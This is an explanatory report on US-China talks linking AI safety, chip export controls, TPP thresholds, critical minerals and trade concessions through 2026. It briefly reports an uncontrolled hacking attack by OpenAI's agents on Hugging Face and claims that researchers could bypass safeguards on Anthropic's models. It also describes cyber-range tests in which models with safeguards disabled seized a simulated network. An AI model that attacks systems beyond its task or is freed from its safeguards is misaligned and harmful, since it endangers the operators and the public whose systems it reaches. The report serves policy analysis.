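# AI safety, trade and national security in bargaining between the United States and China

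## The AI supply chain, export controls and the bargaining powers

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI). They now discuss its dangers at the same meetings where they bargain over tariffs, computer chips and critical minerals such as rare earths and gallium, which industry and armed forces need and few countries supply. US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the first two meetings produced a US$30 billion framework for cutting tariffs, an agreement to communicate better about AI risks, and an extension of the trade truce to 10 January 2027. Under that truce, which began in autumn 2025, each country suspended some of its tariffs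 and export controls against the other.

AI safety here means preventing serious harm from AI systems, whether through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Trade officials have a role in it partly because AI depends on hardware that governments can count and stop at a border. Training a frontier model, one at or near the highest level of general capability, requires tens of thousands of specialised processors, which very few companies can make.

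### From lithography machine to trained model

A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells machines that use it. MacroPolo, formerly the Paulson Institute's think tank on the Chinese economy, said each machine cost more than $150 million and took 18 months to build.

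The most important buyer is TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates chips to other companies' designs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that TSMC does about 90 per cent of the world's advanced fabrication. TSMC makes Nvidia's recent AI chips on a 4-nanometre process, while MacroPolo placed SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, at 7 nanometres (smaller numbers denote newer processes). Taiwan's position is awkward for both powers, since Beijing claims the island and Washington arms it. Aidan Powers-Riggs of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, pointed out in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that even buying chips from an American company ties China more closely to Taiwanese factories. Taiwan's government protects its advantage by barring TSMC from taking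 its newest processes abroad.

A processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips that supply it with data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it. Memory grew from about half of the component cost of leading AI chips at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). China was a large customer, with Samsung alone shipping an estimated 7 million stacks there in December 2024, worth about $1.4 billion, before new US controls closed the market. TSMC joins the memory to the processor in a step called advanced packaging. In 2025 four American designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging by value, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced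 processor output. Memory and packaging therefore limited the world's production of AI chips that year more than processor output did.

The United States is strong in chip design. Nvidia sells the chips that most AI developers want, and American companies also supply the leading chip-design software. Nvidia's main Chinese rival is Huawei. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, a December 2025 paper from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put the processing power of Nvidia's H200 about 32 per cent above that of Huawei's best chip at the time.

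Cloud and AI companies install finished chips in data centres, where the United States again has the largest share. One American cluster, xAI's Colossus, held some 230,000 Nvidia chips by June 2025. Customers in other countries can rent time on such machines over a network (remote access), so a chip and its user can be in different jurisdictions. Developers train a model by running the chips for weeks or months to adjust its internal numbers, called parameters or "weights". US companies lead in training models too, though by less than in hardware, and IFP found that Chinese developers had trained their models overwhelmingly on American chips.

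The trained model is the hardest of these products to control, because anyone who has the file can copy it. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces most export controls, drafted a licence requirement for some model weights. It never enforced the requirement and withdrew it in November 2026. Chips remain the main control point. US controls can cover them even though the key factories are in Taiwan and South Korea, because, as *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China’s Ability* puts it, all high-end chips have "some connection to the United States".

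China has more bargaining power than the United States in minerals. Its companies mine many of the critical ones and control even more of the processing. Separating rare earths takes many chemical steps, and most of the world's capacity to do it is in China. Manufacturers elsewhere need the refined metals, and the magnets made from them, for motors, weapons and electronics. A new mine in another country does not end this dependence if its ore still has to be refined in China. Asia Times reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed critical minerals, with semiconductors and medicines, among the industries in which the United States must "retake sovereignty" from Chinese supply chains. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, writing in the DigiChina forum, argued that Washington could not do this quickly or painlessly for rare earths. Another contributor, Cory Combs of the consultancy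 Trivium China, said China was also strong in batteries and asked whether US data centres would be allowed to use them.

### How an export control works

Congress gave BIS its main powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Export controls under that law generally require the seller to obtain a licence rather than ban the sale outright. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the end user and the end use.

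BIS's list of controlled items gives advanced AI chips one code and computers that contain them another. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS refused to exempt computers with only one such chip, because exporters could then have shipped chips by building them into larger machines. Routers and DNA sequencers fall outside the computer category because they are not general-purpose computers.

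BIS sorts destination countries into groups. China belongs to group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, with Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others. Exporters must consider the end user as well as the destination, because the rules for advanced chips treat the foreign subsidiary of a company headquartered in China much as they treat the parent.

The Entity List is BIS's register of foreign companies, institutes and agencies that need a licence to receive some or all US-controlled goods. BIS added 140 companies to it in a single round in December 2024 (Allen and Goldston 2025, *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*).

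End-use rules restrict what a buyer does with the goods, such as designing weapons or, under a rule of November 2026, renting large amounts of compute (the processing power used to train and run AI models) to companies headquartered in China. End use is the hardest of the four tests to apply, because an exporter must predict it and a buyer can change it after delivery. BIS cited this difficulty as a reason for its controls on China in 2023, saying that Beijing's policy of "military-civil fusion", which directs civilian technology to the armed forces, makes it hard to tell which sales will stay civilian.

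The foreign direct product rule extends US export licensing to goods made abroad with certain US technology, software or equipment. It lets Washington restrict sales of memory chips by Samsung and SK Hynix because both use US machines to make them, as CSIS explained in *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*.

Once an exporter applies, the outcome depends heavily on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials start from refusal and the applicant has to overcome it, so many sellers never apply. Newspaper reports that Washington has "banned" a chip usually refer to this policy. Under case-by-case review, officials have no default answer and weigh the particular buyer, quantity and safeguards, though they can still refuse. The policy also affects how many exporters apply. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year when its *Revision to License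 Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. An administration can therefore loosen or tighten the chip trade a great deal without changing the control list, which makes the review policy convenient to bargain with.

### Measuring a chip

To decide which chips count as advanced, BIS needs a number. Its first attempt, in October 2022, multiplied a chip's operations per second by the bits in each operation and set the limit at 4,800. Exporters complained that nobody had defined an "operation". In 2023 BIS replaced the measure with total processing performance (TPP), which keeps the same basic arithmetic but defines the terms:

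TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of each operation

The formula counts a multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step of AI computing, as two operations. Manufacturers' data sheets do the same. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the formula uses the highest result.

Nvidia's H100 and H200 each perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Multiplying 990 by 16 gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. The chips run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise, and multiplying 1,980 by 8 gives the same TPP. The formula includes bit length so that a designer cannot change the score by quoting speed in a different number format. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* lists the B200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, at 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 36,000.

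BIS controls data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and those with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance per square millimetre is high enough. Published comparisons do not always specify which threshold they use. IFP's statement that the H200 exceeds the threshold almost tenfold is consistent with the 1,600 threshold, while the chip's TPP is about 3.3 times the 4,800 threshold.

TPP leaves out memory. The H100 and H200 have the same processor and the same TPP, but the H200 moves data to and from memory about 40 per cent faster, which matters a great deal when a company runs a trained model for its users. TPP also describes a single chip, while developers use thousands at a time. IFP argues that per-chip figures therefore have limited strategic meaning, since a buyer can make up for weaker chips by linking more of them, though this costs more. BIS has begun to use totals as well.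 Its November 2026 rule on remote access sets a limit of 12 million TPP for a data centre or a group of linked ones, or about 750 H100 or H200 chips according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

### What "AI safety" covers in diplomacy

American and Chinese officials have a fairly short list of dangers in mind when they talk about AI safety. Bessent gave a version of it in September 2026, after he and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng agreed to set up a formal dialogue. *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reported that he named "uncontrollable agents" (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) and non-state actors, including those operating in cyberspace.

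Misuse by non-state actors is the easiest item for both governments to accept, since neither wants criminals or terrorists to use AI to attack a power grid or make a pathogen. Accidents had already happened by that autumn. Bessent cited an uncontrolled hacking attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI tools, and held OpenAI's management responsible. Loss of human control is the same problem on a larger scale, where developers can no longer correct or stop a system. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to the Chinese state agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

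Military escalation is a different danger because it can arise from systems that work as intended. If software recommends or launches a strike faster than a commander can assess it, a false alarm could become a battle. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that both leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), but he did not explain how either side would check compliance.

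The practical work so far is modest compared with the dangers. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports on a November speech in which Bessent described a direct channel for warnings about serious AI incidents and an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release. Washington calls the talks a dialogue on "SI", for "super intelligence", which the White House says Trump and Xi agreed to use in place of "artificial intelligence". Despite the name, the talks are not limited to machines that surpass humans. These officials do not list job losses, copyright or biased decisions, which take up much of the domestic debate about AI.

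### Who bargains

On the American side, the president and the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy, set the direction. The Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, negotiates tariffs and trade agreements. BIS, part of the Commerce Department, issues chip rules and licences. The Treasury normally handles finance and sanctions, but under Bessent it leads the economic talks with Beijing and speaks for the government on the AI dialogue. Bessent is also to chair a new Board of Investment, which will discuss where Chinese companies may invest in the United States.

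The Treasury also influences the chip controls themselves. When it released the remote-access rule, BIS (2026) announced that the rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely say that others wrote their regulations. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale took the wording as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule at all.

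He Lifeng is China's lead official for economic and trade relations with the United States. Under him, the Commerce Ministry works on the details of trade negotiations. It also administers China's export controls, including those on minerals, so it combines tasks that Washington divides between Greer's office and BIS. The ministry announced the first meeting of the two countries' new Board of Trade, held by video on 13 November 2026. The Foreign Ministry manages the wider relationship and states China's position in public. When a reporter asked in December 2025 whether China would buy AMD's AI chips, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian replied that China had already made its position clear and that Washington should keep supply chains stable, according to Pakistan Today's *Chinese vice premier holds call with US treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025).

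That same week He had held a video call with Bessent and Greer about carrying out the trade truce. Officials also raise security disputes through this channel. In July 2026 a person familiar with the talks told Axios that US officials had used the channel to object to Chinese measures meant to deter American national security actions (*Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk*, 2026). Two months later He and Bessent, the officials responsible for the truce, agreed to open the dialogue on AI.

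## Why governments treat AI as national security and economic power

Washington began restricting AI chips in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and years before any model could break into a company's network. By late 2026 the US government had also ordered a developer to cut foreigners off from two of its models, taken a stake in a chipmaker and sent its Treasury secretary to discuss AI risks with Beijing. Three causes explain different parts of this policy: the models have become dangerous, AI has become a large part of the economy, and a few companies and places control what AI needs.

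### What the models can do

On 7 April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. In a few weeks of testing, the model had found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners and some 40 other organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations.

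The US government's first concern was the banks. On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street leaders to the Treasury to make sure they were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Later that month, Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Treasury and other agencies wanted to use the model themselves. Bessent had dealt with Mythos as a threat to the financial system before he discussed AI with Beijing, which helps explain why a finance minister now speaks for the United States on AI risk.

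Beijing took longer to be convinced. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society wrote in the DigiChina forum that Chinese officials at first saw American hype, or a pretext for denying China access, but then began to worry that US companies would develop powerful cyber tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese telecoms and logistics exposed. By August officials regarded Mythos as a potential offensive weapon and resented that China could not have it even for ordinary use, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*. They were also drafting sanctions to use if Washington acted first. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cited a July Reuters report that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's own most advanced models.

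Lee thought Mythos had partly driven the momentum towards AI talks before the May summit. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* made a similar judgement, that the model seemed to have "spooked" a previously hands-off administration into opening a dialogue. Both are outsiders' readings of what moved officials, though the timing fits. Not everyone in China welcomed the American initiative. Some Chinese experts asked why Washington should lead a conversation on safety when it had no basic federal regulation of AI, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*

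Anthropic was describing its own product, so independent tests carry more weight. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, published results from Zero Energy, a simulation of a company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The models started without login credentials and had to take administrative control of the company's research systems. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026)). AISI spent five months building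 the test, and models solved it the first time the institute used it (The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026)).

The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a configuration error let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that AI could reliably breach any hardened organisation, but he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks unaided. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports more moderate results from a different set of tests. GPT-6 Astra's success rate on hard challenges was 39 per cent, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any in the top tier.

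AI has also begun to produce results in cryptography, on which banks, armies and spies depend. On 30 November Anthropic published a new quantum-computer attack found by an internal model. It targets some of the mathematical problems behind encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. A panel of cryptographers concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack did not break the US standards. Other findings, which concern encryption in use today, remain unpublished. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reported that these unpublished findings had led US officials to urge a faster move to newer methods, although the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

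According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026), the New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency, which breaks foreign codes and protects government communications, had asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research. The newspaper also reported that the agency wanted a small team to coordinate any further work with the agency. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies announced no pause but said they had restricted access to the findings. The results are unpublished, so outsiders cannot judge how serious they are. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), argued against slowing the research because other countries and laboratories could make the same discoveries.

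AI's capabilities therefore explain much of what governments did in 2026, including the timing of the talks, but not how the controls began in 2022. At that time, officials were acting on what they expected AI to do for armed forces and intelligence services, and they saw it as part of an existing rivalry with China.

### The money at stake

Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to the company's securities filing of 2 November. It had also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Benjamin Todd estimated in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI together were earning at a rate of $100 billion a year by July. The International Energy Agency expects about $4 trillion of investment related to data centres by 2030, according to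 Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

With sums this large, decisions about AI also affect growth, electricity and share prices. The Nasdaq index fell 5.5 per cent on 5 November, and Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) listed doubts about the returns on AI spending among the reasons. In August, Trump said he was weighing tighter controls on AI but did not want to restrict American companies so much that they would "come in second to China", The Next Web reported.

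On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The models are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt. The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They proposed barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and wanted the government to build up American open models (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). Their examples show that prominent companies have adopted the models, but not that anyone has used them for spying or sabotage.

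Governments treat AI as a security matter because officials think that the same chips and models serve companies and armies, so that commercial and military strength grow together. Size alone does not explain this treatment, since retailing and tourism employ far more people than AI does and governments do not require licences for their exports on security grounds. The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China combined commercial and security aims. It required exporters to certify that the sales would not delay any American customer's order, a commercial condition in a regulation that BIS justified by national security.

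AI's economic importance also gives governments a reason to limit restrictions on it. A control that protects a country's lead may leave its companies with fewer customers, and a ban on Chinese models would raise costs for the American companies that use them. Governments seeking economic power have therefore used subsidies and export promotion as well as restrictions.

### A few suppliers, and the state as an investor

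Governments find it easier to control a technology when only a few companies supply it, as with advanced chips, refined rare earths and the most capable closed models. The Commerce Department needed to write to only one company to restrict Mythos, and the National Security Agency approached only two about cryptography.

That power has limits, which both US allies and rivals noticed. Fortune (2026) reported that when Anthropic's models became unavailable abroad in June, Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI for its cyber defences. Eleven days after the order, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described a new Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, that matched Anthropic's Opus 4.8, a less restricted model than Mythos, at carrying out tasks on its own. No government can recall an open model once people have copied it. Haigh, citing AISI, put open-weight models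 four to six months behind the frontier and expected them to have cyber abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. AISI itself has been more careful, noting that it could not predict from its measurements up to February 2026 whether open models would repeat Mythos's jump.

A government that does not control an input can try to pay for a domestic supply. Beijing has long done this through its policy of technological self-reliance. The main American attempt is the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which provided $39 billion in subsidies for chip manufacturing in the United States and a 25 per cent tax credit. Companies that take the subsidies may not substantially expand advanced chip production in China for ten years. In March 2025 Trump urged Congress to scrap the law, but Congress kept it and in July raised the tax credit to 35 per cent for projects that begin construction by the end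 of 2026.

The administration then turned part of the subsidy into ownership. In August 2025 the government agreed to take about 10 per cent of Intel, the largest American company that both designs and manufactures processors, for $8.9 billion. Most of the money came from CHIPS Act grants that Intel had won but not yet received, and the rest from a programme to make secure chips for the armed forces. The stake makes the government a shareholder in a company whose exports it licenses, though it took no seat on the board. It also obtained a five-year warrant to buy another 5 per cent if Intel gives up majority ownership of its manufacturing business, which gives Intel a reason to keep its factories even if investors would prefer to sell them.

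The administration set out its wider programme in July 2025 in *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which lists more than 90 actions for federal agencies. These include faster permits for data centres, exports of complete American AI systems to allies, stricter enforcement of chip controls and support for American open-weight models. The plan is a policy statement with no legal force of its own, so its effect depends on later orders and rules. Trump signed three executive orders with it, including one on data-centre permits and one on AI exports. On 2 June 2026 he signed another order setting up voluntary cooperation between the government and developers over the release of frontier models, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*.

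These policies are good evidence that Washington treats chip production as a strategic asset. They are weaker evidence that concentration of supply caused the policy, because politicians also wanted factory jobs, and the chip shortage that stopped car plants during the pandemic was a major reason for the CHIPS Act. Concentration better explains why governments use export controls in particular. If there were many suppliers, a licence requirement would have little effect.

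### What the security label changes

US agencies normally have to publish a draft regulation, invite comments and wait before the final rule takes effect. The Export Control Reform Act exempts export controls from these requirements, which allowed the January rule to take effect on the day it was published, without a prior draft. BIS also did not have to analyse the rule's effect on small businesses. A Trump order requires agencies to offset new regulations by repealing old ones, but it did not apply because the rule's main direct benefit was to national security.

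That rule made it easier to sell chips to China. The November 2026 rule used the same powers to restrict Chinese companies' use of chips abroad. Calling AI a security matter gives officials more freedom to tighten or loosen controls, and to change their minds quickly, so it evidently does not determine which they will do.

The November rule also took effect on publication, on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Its legal basis is less secure than that of the January rule. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and it had supported a bill, which Congress never passed, to give it authority over remote access. BIS issued the rule anyway, and WilmerHale questioned whether the law allows every part of it. The label also affects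 who decides. The Treasury and the National Security Council, which wrote the November rule, also shape the talks with Beijing, so the people who bargain over chip controls can now draft them.

Washington went furthest in June 2026, after a US company told senior officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models and use their full hacking abilities. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including those employed by Anthropic in the United States, could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not separate out foreign users at short notice, so it shut both models down for everyone. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government did not publish the letter. Mondaq called the approach novel because the Commerce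 Department had never before treated a model itself as a controlled item or access to one as an export.

Two weeks later Lutnick exempted a group of trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5, and on 30 June the department withdrew all the restrictions after a security review (Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The restrictions, set out in one unpublished letter, had for 18 days controlled worldwide access to two of the most capable models then available.

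### Securitisation and its critics

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued that issues become security issues through a process they called securitisation. Someone in authority presents a problem as a threat to the survival of something people value, such as the state or the economy. Securitisation succeeds only if the relevant audience accepts the claim. The authorities can then take exceptional measures, such as secrecy or emergency powers, that people would not tolerate in ordinary politics. Buzan and his co-authors studied how such claims succeed and left aside whether the threats are real. They generally preferred to return issues to ordinary debate, where opponents can question both the danger and the remedy.

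The June letter fits the theory well because it appealed to national security, was secret and used the law in an untested way. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department met resistance when it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain security risk after a quarrel with the company, and by April a federal court had put the label on hold, according to ASIS International.

The January rule fits the theory less well. BIS needed no emergency to avoid public comment, because Congress had exempted export controls years before. The French security scholar Didier Bigo explained such cases better in *Security and Immigration* (2002). He argued that the theory gives too much weight to dramatic declarations, and that much security policy comes from the daily routines of officials whose job is to manage threats. Thierry Balzacq criticized the theory in *The Three Faces of Securitization* (2005) on different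 grounds, arguing that an audience's response depends on events as well as words. Mythos supports his point, since Chinese officials distrusted the American account of it but grew alarmed anyway.

Critics of the AI industry ask who gains from talk of a race. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, argued in *2023 Landscape* that technology companies invoke competition with China to resist regulation at home. Critics can also point to Anthropic's more recent announcement of Mythos, which described the model's abilities as another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI and also listed what partners would pay to use the model after their free credits ran out. Chipmakers have received subsidies justified on security grounds. Officials gain too. The Treasury, for example, gained a role in writing chip rules.

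Treating AI as a matter of national security does not always benefit companies. In June, Anthropic, the American developer most hostile to Beijing, lost the use of its best products for more than two weeks on national security grounds. Companies may have a motive to exaggerate cyber risk, but that does not prove they do, and outsiders can check much of what they say. The maintainers of OpenBSD repaired the flaw that Mythos found, and AISI, which has no model to sell, measured what Astra could do and published the caveats with the results. A security institute could also benefit from alarming findings, which is a reason to want more testers. Irregular, a private company using different methods, also found a large increase in capability.

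The critics have a stronger case when they question the remedy. AISI measured whether a model could take over a network, and the result does not depend on the user's nationality. A method of getting round a model's safeguards works as well for a criminal in Ohio as for an officer in Beijing, yet the June letter sorted users by citizenship. Measurements can show that a danger exists, but a government's choice between export controls, rules for its own developers and an agreement with its rival is political.

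## What Washington and Beijing have put on the table

Most of what the two governments have exchanged since autumn 2025 is not directly related to AI. They have bargained over tariffs on toys, orders for aircraft, and shipments of soybeans and metals, under a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027. AI safety formally became part of the agenda in September 2026, when the officials who had been negotiating tariffs took it on.

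### What the United States can offer

At the Washington summit that month, the two governments agreed to seek lower tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. The United States would lower tariffs on Chinese small appliances, toys, holiday decorations and children's car seats. China would lower tariffs on American farm goods, fish, timber, cosmetics and medical devices, according to the White House fact sheet reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry said that about 90 per cent of the products would return to "most-favoured-nation" rates, the ordinary tariffs that World Trade Organization members charge one another (Li, *China announces 10 outcomes from latest trade talks with US*, 2026).

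In 2024, before the tariff war, the United States imported about $439 billion of goods from China and exported about $144 billion there. The deal covers equal sums in each direction, so it would apply to roughly 7 per cent of that year's imports and 21 per cent of its exports. The White House described a consensus on "recommendations", and the two sides had still not completed the deal in mid-November, according to a Reuters report cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Washington could still impose new duties after an investigation into Chinese overcapacity in manufacturing, which Trade Representative Greer expects to finish by the end of the year. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that these duties would not push the overall rate above the levels in existing trade deals (The Straits Times, *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*).

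AI chips are not part of the tariff bargain. The new Board of Trade, which Trump and Xi chartered in May to manage bilateral trade, covers only "non-sensitive goods". The president and BIS decide on chips separately, and the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy with a licence is the H200. Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, Trump suggested on Fox News that the United States might sell Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the best. After the summit he again left open only the sale of older chips, and acknowledged that China would develop its own if it could not buy American ones (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). A later president could ignore his suggestion about future sales.

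Changes at Nvidia in November made American intentions harder to read. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and a leading supporter of chip sales to China, resigned after allegations that an acquaintance was a Chinese spy. The administration then sought to close loopholes in the chip controls, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Trump lobbied Nvidia to bring Huang back, and it did, but the new restrictions stayed in force. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official now at Georgetown University, told Bloomberg that Trump's intervention reassured Beijing that he believed in technology exports to China, whatever other officials wanted.

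Washington suspended a rule that extended the restrictions on blacklisted Chinese companies to their subsidiaries, but it kept the blacklist itself, the Entity List. Chinese analysts told Li that the talks had not yet addressed the chip controls or what they called a unilateral crackdown on Chinese companies.

Access to American investment opportunities is the vaguest item. When the two governments set up the Board of Investment in September, the White House did not name any industry it would open or specify a sum. Xi said at the White House that he hoped the United States would treat Chinese companies fairly, according to Xinhua's *Xi's remarks at arrival ceremony at the White House* (2026). So far the board gives China a place to raise complaints but no promise that Washington will approve any particular deal.

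### What China can offer

China's strongest offer is access to minerals. The US Geological Survey estimates that in 2025 China produced 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, the raw form of a metal used in radar and power electronics. It estimates that China also mined 36 per cent of the world's antimony, which is used in ammunition and flame retardants. The survey lists China as the leading producer and exporter of germanium metal, used in infrared lenses and optical fibre, but does not give a share. According to the International Energy Agency, China refined about 90 per cent of the world's supply of the rare earths used in magnets in 2024.

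China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, the day after BIS's large round of additions to the Entity List. It suspended the ban in November 2025 as part of the truce. On 24 November 2026, three days before the suspension was due to end, the Commerce Ministry extended it to 10 January, when the rest of the truce expires.

Rare earths have been more difficult. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), China agreed in May to address American concerns about shortages of elements such as yttrium, scandium and neodymium, and about its restrictions on selling processing equipment. In September the White House said only that the two countries "continue to work" on the problem, aiming to return shipments to "appropriate levels". By the Shenzhen summit, shipments were still far below their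 level before the trade war escalated in 2025. Export licensing makes such delays easy, because officials can approve applications slowly without announcing a new restriction or openly breaking a promise.

China has also promised to buy American goods:

| Goods | What the White House announced | Delivery by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Soybeans | 25 million tonnes a year from 2026 to 2028 | On track for 2026 |
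| Other farm goods | At least $17 billion a year to 2028, with a part-year amount for 2026 | Only a fraction |
| Boeing aircraft | An initial 200 | A China Southern subsidiary agreed to buy 50 |
| Coal | At least 10 million tonnes in both 2027 and 2028 | Not yet due |

The aircraft order was Boeing's largest from a Chinese airline since 2017. Purchases suit both leaders because state-owned companies can place orders when Beijing wants to reward Washington, and Trump can show the results to farmers and factory workers. China can also withhold purchases. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that China wanted lower American tariffs on its consumer goods before it committed to buying more.

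Finally, Beijing can decide whether its own companies buy the American chips that Washington licenses for sale. Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that there had been a "paucity of orders" for the H200 because China was trying to build its own chip industry. If Chinese officials would rather companies bought from Huawei, looser US licensing is worth less to them as a concession than Washington might assume.

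### Weaponised interdependence

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains how countries can turn trade links into weapons. Farrell and Newman pointed out that global networks often depend on a few hubs, so some countries can do much more damage than others. A government with legal power over a hub can collect information about the people who use it (the "panopticon effect") and can cut off an opponent (the "chokepoint effect"). Many earlier scholars had thought that economic ties would restrain governments because both sides would lose if they broke them.

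One of Farrell and Newman's main examples was SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use to arrange international payments. US officials obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorist funds, and in 2012 American and European pressure led the network to disconnect Iranian banks. Farrell and Newman stressed that a government that controls a hub also needs laws and agencies capable of using it. For chips, the United States has BIS, the Entity List and rules that cover goods made abroad. China built its own system later, with an export control law that took effect in 2020.

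The two systems came into conflict in autumn 2025. On 29 September, BIS extended the Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed entities. Previously, a listed manufacturer could often obtain American technology through a subsidiary that BIS had not named. Under the new rule, suppliers had to find out who owned their customers, and a company could face restrictions without appearing on any list.

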